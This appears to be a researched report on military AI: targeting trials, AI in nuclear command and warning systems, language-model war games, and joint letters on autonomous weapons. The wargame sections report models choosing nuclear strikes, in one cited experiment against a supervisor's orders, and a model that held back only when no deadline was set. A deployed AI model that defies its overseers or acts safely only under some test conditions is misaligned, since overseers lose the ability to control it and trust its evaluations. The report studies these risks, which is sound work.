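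The second would take place during a real campaign. Armies rarely introduce software everywhere at once, so a command could draw lots to decide which units get it first, while all units operate under the same rules and in similar areas. Investigators who didn't know which units had the software would count the civilian casualties. They would need to report deaths per month as well as deaths per strike, in case the software also led to more strikes. If the software cut the share of strikes that wrongly kill civilians from 2% to 1%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 2,300 strikes in each group, and the American campaign in Iran was easily large enough for that.

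The results could support different policies. If officers with software approved fewer wrong targets than officers working alone when they had ten minutes, but not when they had 20 seconds, a minimum review time would be sensible. If officers missed most of the planted errors however long they had, governments could no longer offer officers' approval as a safeguard. If the units with software killed fewer civilians overall, critics of decision support would have to explain why armies should do without it.

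Secrecy is the main obstacle, although governments already collect some of the data. Congress requires the Pentagon to report on civilian harm. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report, made public in August 2026, which accepted that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians. Congress could also require the Pentagon to state, for every strike, not only those that went wrong, whether software proposed the target and how long a person spent reviewing it.

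## Whether AI in command makes escalation and nuclear use more likely

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nobody can compare nuclear crises with and without AI as one might compare air strikes. The evidence comes from calculations about false alarms, a few near misses, and war games, many of which are now played by language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The experiments that make headlines let a model decide whether to launch, which is the role governments are least likely to give it, and there has been much less testing of the more likely roles.

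### Where AI could enter nuclear command

More than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear policy met in Washington in February 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports what they discussed. Participants said that AI was already part of some nuclear command systems, and they listed eight areas where it could be used. Some, such as maintenance and weapons research, have little to do with a leader's choices in a crisis. Five others do:

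- Early warning: infrared satellites and radars detect launches, and software already does much of the processing. AI could combine their data with records of past launches and with intelligence on an enemy's readiness.
- Intelligence analysis: machine-learning tools already do much of the first sorting of American satellite images, because there are too many for people to look at.
- Communications: AI could find new routes for orders after an attack has cut the usual ones.
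- Planning: it could help draw up strike options that the prepared plans don't contain.
- Advice: it could tell a leader what each option would probably lead to.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the American Joint Staff, wrote a paper for the meeting that describes how software's role in advising a president could grow in small steps. An American president today can consult the "Black Book", a binder of reference material for urgent nuclear decisions. The first step could be to put its pages on a tablet, which would seem to change nothing. The next version might link to databases, and a later one might use the president's searches to predict what he wants to know and show it unasked. The tablet could eventually recommend a course of action, with pros and cons, faster than a human adviser could. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but is probably riskier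 than the one before.

In a hypothetical crisis some years from now, a president who still makes the launch decision is woken at three in the morning. One program has classified bright spots on a satellite image as missiles. Another has rated the enemy's readiness as high because several submarines left port. A third has sorted incoming messages by urgency and ranked a radar station's report that it has detected nothing fourteenth. The planning software offers three options, each of which she would have to order before the missiles land. She decides freely, which satisfies a rule that a human must decide, but if the first program is wrong, she has almost no way of finding out.

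People worried that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even before language models were widely used. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported on workshops at RAND, an American research organisation. In one scenario, a commander launches a strike on the advice of an AI assistant that has been fed wrong information.

Another scenario from those workshops doesn't require AI in the command system. Nuclear states hide missiles on lorries and submarines so that enough survive an attack to retaliate. If a rival's AI gets good at finding them, a state may feel pressure to fire its missiles early in a crisis for fear of losing them. That fear could have the same effect even if the tracking worked badly, since the state can't easily test its rival's software.

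### Why most alarms would be false

A very accurate warning system can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. The following numbers are invented:

- The system examines 1,000 harmless events a year, such as missile tests, space launches and odd reflections.
- A real attack happens once in 100 years.
- The system recognises 99.9% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events.

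A warning system that is 99.9% accurate would raise about 100 false alarms if it examined 100,000 harmless events over a century. If there were also one real attack in that time, the system would almost certainly detect it, but only about one in 101 of its alarms would be real.

The general formula is P(attack given an alarm) = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f), where p is the share of events that are attacks, s is the share of attacks the system recognises, and f is the share of harmless events it flags. Because p is about one in 100,000 here, people should believe an alarm only if f is tiny.

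| Harmless events wrongly flagged (f) | False alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 91% |

One way to reach the bottom row is to use two kinds of sensor, as the United States does with infrared and radar. If each wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly flag only one in a million.

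AI could weaken this protection if a single program interprets both feeds, because one flaw can then corrupt both. Suppose one in 20 of the events that cause a false reading from the first sensor now also causes one from the second. The joint error rate becomes one in 20,000, which means five false alarms a century, and only about one alarm in six is real.

The share of events that are attacks also changes with politics. In a crisis so severe that one event in 1,000 was an attack, about half the alarms from even the system in the top row would be real. Long suggests that AI could quickly add intelligence on an enemy's readiness to the assessment, which amounts to updating p. This would help officers dismiss false alarms in quiet times, but in a crisis it would make a false alarm more convincing, just when leaders are most inclined to act on one.

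Long considers the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the risk from today's partly automated system. This is plausible, since software can learn what a harmless launch looks like from decades of tests. But he gives no error rates for either system. There is also no record of a real mass attack, so engineers can estimate s only by simulation. If they fear missing an attack, they will probably make the system more sensitive, which will raise f.

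### What a doubting officer adds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when Soviet satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

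Petrov expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense to him. Ground radar showed nothing, and he knew the satellite system was new and had faults. He later said he had not been certain.

To include his first reason in the arithmetic, suppose that an alarm in that tense autumn was as likely to be real as false, and that a real first strike would begin with so few missiles only one time in 50, while a malfunction would nearly always show just a few. The chance of an attack then falls from 50% to about 2%. Petrov considered whether anyone would start a war with so few missiles, which the computer did not do when it checked the picture for missiles.

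James Johnson, a security scholar, argues that AI decision support will be fundamentally destabilising because it replaces human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition. The obvious supporting example, Petrov, is less conclusive than it looks. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His superiors and then the Soviet leadership would also have had to believe the warning, while the radars continued to show nothing. Nobody knows whether a war would have followed if he had reported the warning as real. Modern software might also have recognised the reflection and never raised the alarm.

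A programmer could give the machine Petrov's rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike. But an enemy could exploit that rule by opening with five missiles aimed at the leadership, a tactic Scharre calls "behavioral hacking".

Petrov doubted his system because it was new. An officer whose system has run for 20 years without a false alarm has little reason to doubt it and no practice at doing so. More reliable software could therefore let more false alarms past the officers who check it. Suppose an old system produces ten false alarms a decade and officers catch 99% of them, so that one gets past them every century. Better software cuts the number to one a decade, but officers trust it more and catch only 80%, so two get past them every century. These numbers are made up, but the experiments on automation bias give some reason to expect officers to catch a smaller share of false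 alarms as they come to trust a system more.

### Human players, and the first games with language models

In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues had human players fight a conventional conflict with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The players also escalated on purpose, setting their machines to more or less autonomous modes to signal resolve. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate. A single exploratory game like this can reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how likely that route is, and this one did not test nuclear decisions.

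Researchers then replaced the human players with language models, which made it practical to play the same game many times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a model play eight imaginary countries at once for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each.

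GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons in the simulations. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nuclear strikes made up between 0.1% and 0.2% of actions. Because each run contained hundreds of actions, GPT-3.5 still averaged 1.2 nuclear strikes per simulated fortnight in the scenario that began without any conflict. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training once produced "We have it! Let's use it" as the reason for a nuclear strike, and it chose such strikes about 7% of the time.

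All five models escalated at the start, on a scale that Rivera and colleagues devised. The scale assigned 60 points to a nuclear strike, four to an act of military posturing and minus two to a peaceful gesture, so a country needed two peaceful gestures to offset one act of posturing. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for judging whether any of them was warlike. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and said that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive.

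Only one of these studies compared AI models with human experts. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, to respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They then had three OpenAI models simulate teams facing the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

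The models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon choose targets. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. The game had no nuclear option, so it can't show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons.

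Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are out of date, but the general pattern has held up in some later work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models that found similar risks, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning didn't help. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) is more hopeful. It tested two simple changes in a 14-day game with 27 actions, using a small model without safety training. The changes required little expertise and showed promise in reducing escalation. If that holds for larger models, some of the aggression in these games comes from how people set the models up and is fairly easy to reduce.

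### The 95% figure

The best-known result comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention, and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

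In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a strike on a military target short of all-out war. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, but a rule that sometimes escalated moves to represent accidents changed it to all-out war.

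The 95% is a share of games, not of the models' decisions. Games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would contain at least one. The moves were not independent, so this isn't an estimate, but it shows how a modest rate per decision can produce a high rate per game.

The rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities counted in full only once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably "survive and dominate". Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose one. But the models had little to gain from conceding in a game where one side's loss was the other's gain.

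The rules can't explain everything, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline, and it lost all four it played against other models. When it knew the game would end on a certain turn, it escalated sharply and won six of eight games. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it was safe.

Threats rarely worked either. After a nuclear-level action (anything from a signal to a strike), the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary from AI Frontiers, quotes a newspaper headline that called the models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, and accepts it as accurate. But the tournament had no human players. Payne compares the models with real leaders since 1945, who weren't playing a game that rewarded nuclear use.

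### The same model in three experiments

Two newer experiments show how much the results depend on the set-up. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised an imaginary country on its final move in a contest over resources. Only that country had nuclear weapons, launching them guaranteed victory, and the enemy couldn't retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics.

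When the country was certain to win without a strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched one in 40% of runs with an English prompt, but in none with the same prompt in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in Japanese to the English prompt gave a rate of 37%, while adding one to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%. A general who asked a model to explain its reasoning in full would probably not expect the request to change the advice that much. Five of the other models launched a strike in most runs whatever the language.

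*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, is the largest test. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers created versions with different real countries as the decision-maker. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

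All three research teams tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payne | Games without a deadline | 1 game in 6 |
| Payne | Games with a deadline | 8 games in 8 |
| Touchent | One move, certain victory, no retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Multiple choice for a real country | Less than 2% of answers |

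These figures measure different things, and a game offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Still, an estimate of how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear strike means little without a description of the situation and the instructions.

The games also do not predict what a state would do. In a game, a researcher gives the model its goal, and nobody dies if it chooses badly. A government has generals, allies and ministers who may object, and it can call the enemy or wait for more information. The games' menus of options leave out many such choices. When Jensen and colleagues added a "None of the above" option to a small sample of questions, the models picked it in 19% of escalation answers. An armed force would also write its own instructions and connect the model to its own documents, which could make the model more cautious or more aggressive than the version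 sold to the public.

The games are better evidence of whether the advice is stable. Jensen and colleagues found that when a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. If a model proposes a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an official who wants that recommendation has a 67% chance of getting it at least once in five attempts. Human advisers are inconsistent too, and the study had no human answers to compare, but a president can ask an adviser why she has changed her mind.

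The answers also depended on which country the models advised. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the answers may reflect those doctrines.

### Would any government let a machine launch?

The commentary in AI Frontiers argues that these experiments study a decision no government will hand over to AI. Its main reason is that political leaders, especially dictators, don't give up the most important decision they could ever make. An enemy could also try to fool the AI with false data, and there has never been a nuclear war for it to learn from. American law and an understanding between Washington and Beijing are further obstacles.

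The commentary adds that armed forces have little need for such a machine. AI helps them find small, moving targets, but most nuclear targets are large and chosen long in advance. In a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none concerned nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, because a state is unlikely to advertise such a project in a published tender.

The Soviet Union complicates the argument about dictators. It built a semi-automated system called Perimetr which, once activated and if certain conditions were met, would allow a nuclear launch without further action by the leadership. According to Long, it did so because Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession and didn't trust their generals enough to delegate the decision, but wanted to be sure of retaliating if they were killed. A ruler with the same problem today might find an AI copy of himself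 an attractive successor. So a distrustful dictator may refuse to share the decision while he is alive and still want a machine to make it after his death.

The sceptics are probably right about the United States for now. Paul Scharre and his co-author argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) found in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning, conventional operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of command systems.

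That is compatible with what the Washington roundtable heard about AI already being present in nuclear command, because the two claims concern different functions. A machine that protects a communications network or sorts satellite images doesn't decide on a launch. But the images can help determine what a leader believes about an enemy, and a president who would never obey a computer may still trust a map it has drawn. The argument that leaders won't surrender their judgement doesn't address this influence.

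The AI Frontiers commentary warns that an AI arms race makes governments feel less secure, that deepfakes and overconfidence make miscalculation more likely, and that new weapons leave less time to decide.

### Could AI make a crisis safer?

There is a reasonable case for using more AI. Long thinks better analysis of satellite images may help prevent mistakes such as the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A state might also need fewer nuclear weapons if AI could quickly reassign targets after a missile failed, although he ranks software that redesigns an attack in real time among the riskier uses.

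In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, says that humans should keep every decision but that planners should use AI to forecast how an enemy would react. In his example, American forces consider destroying a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The model's forecast, which he invented as an illustration, gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks in return, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. He argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict reactions better than people can.

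If a model estimates a 12% chance of nuclear retaliation, checking that estimate would require dozens of similar crises, and there have been none. Researchers could test the model on conventional crises, where there is a record, but accuracy on those might not carry over to nuclear ones.

Peters wants a model to take account of individual Chinese leaders, and the war games offer some evidence on whether models can. The models that Lamparth and colleagues tested made no significant distinction between a team of pacifists and a team of "aggressive sociopaths". Newer models may do better. Of the answers advising China that Jensen and colleagues reviewed, a quarter mentioned the country's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

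In Payne's games, Claude's forecast of its opponent's next move was close 66% of the time, but the worst errors came under deadlines. In the final turn of one game, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's record of not following through on its threats and predicted a conventional attack, just as GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes. A good average can therefore hide failures in the cases a planner cares about most. Human intelligence services have made similar mistakes, so the games don't show that AI is worse.

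Participants at the Washington roundtable were more worried about speed. One panellist argued that delay is valuable in itself because it gives diplomats and officers time to talk to the other side. General Anthony Cotton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate" decision-making, though under human authority.

Whether faster analysis is dangerous depends on how people use the time it saves. A leader traditionally has about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response. If software cuts the analysis from eight minutes to two, she gains six minutes to look for a mistake or call her opponent, unless her armed forces shorten the procedure by six minutes because the software makes that possible.

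AI Frontiers warns that hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around radars and defences, could cut the whole period to less than ten minutes. This may overstate the change for a state with good satellites, which can still detect the launch even if they can't show where the weapon is going. A state that relies on ground radar would have more to fear and more reason to use software for the checking.

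The roundtable participants did not agree on whether AI makes nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous. They wanted each use of AI judged separately, and they wanted people and software tested together, including on how they respond to false alarms. One such test could show warning crews a convincing false attack, give half of the crews an AI system's confident assessment of it, and count how many crews in each group report a malfunction.

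## Joint letters, campaigns and statements

Since 2013, members of all three communities have signed joint texts on autonomous weapons, nuclear command or AI in general. Because all signatories had to accept the same wording, some drafters included everyone's reasons so that each person could find at least one to support, while others removed whatever would have made somebody refuse to sign. A long list of names therefore shows that many people accepted a text, but not that they shared a reason for it.

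### The campaign's first statement

Nine non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, in London on 23 April 2013. Representatives of seven of them had founded it in New York in October 2012, and Human Rights Watch supplied the first coordinator. Several members had worked for the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Alongside humanitarian groups, the steering committee included the Pugwash Conferences, a network of scientists that has worked against nuclear weapons since 1957, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. Jürgen Altmann, the physicist who later wrote with Frank Sauer about swarms and strategic stability, co-founded the robot arms control committee.

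*Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the launch statement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, contains lawyers' arguments about legal judgement and accountability, then security scholars' arguments about an arms race and states going to war more readily. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, added the moral objection that letting machines make life-or-death decisions crosses a fundamental line.

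The statement did not suggest that the weapons could threaten humanity's survival. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chaired the robot arms control committee, described killer robots as computer-directed weapons that an enemy could hack, jam or fool, not self-willed "Terminator" machines. So people could join the campaign even if they thought fears of runaway AI were nonsense.

The founders of Stop Killer Robots demanded a complete ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. The campaign now seeks a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, the two-tier approach, which is much closer to the ICRC's position. The humanitarian groups agree on a remedy today partly because the campaign gave up its demand for a total ban.

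### Three letters from people who build AI

On 28 July 2015, at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, the Future of Life Institute (2015) released an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The idea came from Stuart Russell, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015).

The researchers' main argument in the letter was that if any major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race would almost certainly follow. Because the weapons need no rare materials, they wrote, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. The researchers also compared themselves with chemists who don't want to build chemical weapons, and feared that military uses would turn the public against AI in general.

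The letter omits the two humanitarian arguments at the top of the campaign's list, which are about whether a machine could obey the law of war and who would answer for its mistakes. It mentions the debate over whether robots would save soldiers' lives or make war more likely, then turns to the arms race, which it calls the key question.

The letter's qualifications made it easier to sign. The word "offensive" exempts the guns that defend ships against missiles. "Meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 had brought into the debate, leaves room for disagreement about how much control is enough. The researchers also wrote that AI could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, so someone who supported most military AI could still sign. This fits the survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues four years later, in which AI researchers objected far more to autonomous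 weapons than to other military work.

By a later count, 20,171 people had signed the letter, but only 2,981 of them (about 15%) were AI or robotics researchers. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), notes that two of the centre's co-founders and three of its advisers had signed. The letter doesn't mention human extinction, which the centre was set up to study. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) welcomed the letter the day it came out, though it included only about half of the campaign's arguments.

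Company founders followed in August 2017, when Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gathered signatures for the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). The UN had cancelled the first meeting of the new group of government experts, planned for the day after the letter's publication, because some states hadn't paid their contributions. The letter had 116 signatories at its release, and UNSW's *Open Letter to UN* gives a later total of 137 founders from 28 countries. Before the letter, only one company, Clearpath Robotics in Canada, had formally called for a ban.

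The founders warned of wars fought on a larger scale than ever and faster than people can comprehend, and of weapons that despots could turn on their populations or hackers could take over. But they asked states only to work hard at preventing an arms race and to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The text does not contain the word "ban" or the phrase "human control". Fortune (2017) noticed that the press release went further, announcing that the group wanted a ban on the weapons' use.

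That difference matters when someone cites the letter as evidence of what AI companies wanted. The signatories included the founder of a French firm that the defence company Thales had bought, and a former naval warfare officer from Singapore who ran a robotics company. Either might have supported a ban, but the letter didn't commit them to one. It was still useful to campaigners. Within about ten days, the campaign's coordinator was drawing diplomats' attention to it at a meeting Germany had convened, according to Human Rights Watch (2017).

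The Future of Life Institute released its third text, the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. Signatories agreed that nobody should ever delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. The pledge gives a "moral component" to this position, that machines would take lives for which others, or nobody, would be culpable. It also makes a strategic case, a "powerful pragmatic argument" that the weapons would destabilise every country and could become instruments of oppression. Human rights advocates could sign for the first reason and security scholars for the second, so a signature doesn't show which reason persuaded the signatory.

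More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed at the launch, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018). The organisations include Google DeepMind, Article 36, the Estonian Human Rights Centre, New Zealand's branch of the killer-robots campaign and Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Meredith Whittaker, who later co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, signed as an individual.

Unlike the two earlier letters, the pledge committed its signatories not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. A robotics firm with military customers might have had to turn down work, but most signatories, such as a vineyard robot company or a philosophy department, would not have built weapons anyway. The pledge includes no way to check whether signatories kept their promise. Its request to governments, for "strong international norms, regulations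 and laws", is also fairly open. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, told its members that by signing, it had pledged to seek a ban.

### The UN and the Red Cross

António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, made their first joint appeal on 5 October 2023. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* lists "humanitarian, legal, ethical and security concerns". It describes the targeting of people by machines as a moral line not to be crossed, and warns that weapons which seem to reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians may make conflicts more likely. Guterres and Spoljaric asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and limit what the others can target, where and for how long they can operate, and how much force they can use.

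They supported their case by noting that the scientists and industry leaders responsible for the technology had also warned about it, but they didn't specify which warnings they meant. The letters of 2015 and 2017 were about weapons, but the best-known warning of 2023 was the Future of Life Institute's letter asking laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. They may therefore have counted people who signed the 2023 letter out of concern about chatbots and lost jobs as supporters of a weapons treaty.

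A year later, the UN's advisory body on AI, which also commissioned the poll of 348 experts, took up the appeal in its final report. It urged states to act on the 2026 deadline and counted 120 governments in favour of a new treaty. Its reasons also came from more than one community: arms races, a lower threshold for conflict, the spread of weapons to armed groups, and departures from humanitarian law. It wanted clear red lines around unlawful uses of AI, "including relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously".

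Read literally, this would make it unlawful for a ship to use AI to pick out and shoot down incoming missiles, which the ICRC would allow within limits. The members may have meant only human targets, because they had just written that nobody should automate "kill decisions". They described the report as a majority consensus that no member had to endorse in full, so it doesn't show how many supported this line.

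Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026 but asked for less, calling for negotiations to begin when in 2023 they had wanted them finished by 2026. They also dropped a sentence that had called it unacceptably dangerous to let machine learning control autonomous weapons. That sentence would have ruled out most modern image recognition in such weapons, including those aimed at tanks. The new text, published by the ICRC, calls for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" without specifying which weapons to prohibit and which to restrict. PBS News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* noted that it stopped short of a blanket ban.

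The 2026 appeal again cites the engineers' warnings, this time explicitly from people developing autonomous weapons. By then, AI researchers had written letters, the heads of the UN and the Red Cross had cited scientists' alarm, and the UN's advisers had endorsed the appeal. Each step gave the demand more political weight but added almost no new evidence about what the weapons do.

### Red lines with the weapons in the small print

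The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) has a broader range of signatories than any of the weapons letters. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two non-profits, organised it with Russell's Berkeley centre and released it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations now support it.

Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed it, as did Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Catastrophic-risk researchers are well represented, including Russell, Max Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks. So are people at AI companies, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisations listed include Peace Movement Aotearoa, which coordinated the killer-robots campaign in New Zealand when it began (Scoop, 2013), but not Stop Killer Robots or Human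 Rights Watch.

The signatories asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines for AI by the end of 2026. They warned of engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation, mass unemployment, human rights violations and "national and international security concerns". Their text doesn't mention autonomous weapons or nuclear command, which appear only in the campaign's FAQ as examples of lines that governments might draw. The organisers add that the campaign doesn't focus on endorsing any specific line and that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views.

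Newspaper readers could easily have got another impression from The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), which gave the command of nuclear arsenals and lethal autonomous weapons as its first examples. The signatories may well oppose both, but signing this text doesn't show that they do.

### Nobel laureates at the Vatican

In July 2025, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago to discuss how to prevent nuclear war. Their declaration (Nobel Laureate Assembly, 2025) described nuclear war as the only challenge that could end civilisation in an afternoon. A successor assembly met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome, from 14 to 16 July 2026, and added AI to its title alongside nuclear weapons.

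The guest list was also wider. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) lists more than 200 participants, including 30 laureates and laureate organisations, former heads of state, and 20 leading figures in AI, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Five cardinals addressed the meeting and a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences participated, according to OSV News' *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a clarion call*. Pugwash, which helped lead the killer-robots campaign at its launch, was an organising partner, according to its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026).

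The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which the participants adopted, warns that AI in nuclear systems leaves little time for human judgement, or replaces it, and that nuclear-armed states are entering an equally dangerous race in AI. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, reviews of how vulnerable nuclear forces are to hacking and manipulation, and more time for leaders to make decisions. Beyond the military, it calls for a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI and opposes letting AI systems improve themselves automatically unless people can monitor and stop the process.

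The declaration doesn't mention autonomous weapons, which is surprising given the host. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* describes *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI that Pope Leo XIV issued in May, as background to the meeting. According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), the Pope wrote in the encyclical that decisions to use lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

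### The red-lines call and the Vatican declaration compared

The Global Call and the Vatican declaration came out ten months apart, and some people supported both. Juan Manuel Santos, the former president of Colombia, signed the Global Call and later the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's text. The two documents share the phrase "meaningful human control" but differ on almost everything else about military AI.

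| | Global Call (2025) | Vatican declaration (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What humans should control | Advanced AI in general | Nuclear command and launch |
| Autonomous weapons | Absent from the text; an example in the questions and answers | Absent |
| Nuclear command | Absent from the text; an example in the questions and answers | Treaty against "reckless integration" of AI |
| Threats to human survival | No mention of extinction | "Existential threats" and "our survival" |
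| Pace of AI development | No request to slow down | Coordinated slowdown |
| Opposition to all military AI | None | None |
| Deadline | End of 2026 | None for AI |

The phrase "meaningful human control" has lasted because people can apply it to different things. In the researchers' 2015 letter, it meant control over a weapon. In the Vatican declaration, it means control over the launch of nuclear missiles, and in the Global Call, it means that people can still direct AI systems that may soon surpass them. A weapon could meet the first definition but not the last, for example if an officer approved every strike it proposed but nobody could switch it off.

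The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does not use the word "extinction". One of its organisers said on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI, that the omission was deliberate because most of the heads of state and organisations would otherwise have refused to sign. The drafters wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which they saw as the step before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Catastrophic-risk researchers could still read extinction, their main fear, into the text, while a former president could sign it without endorsing that fear.

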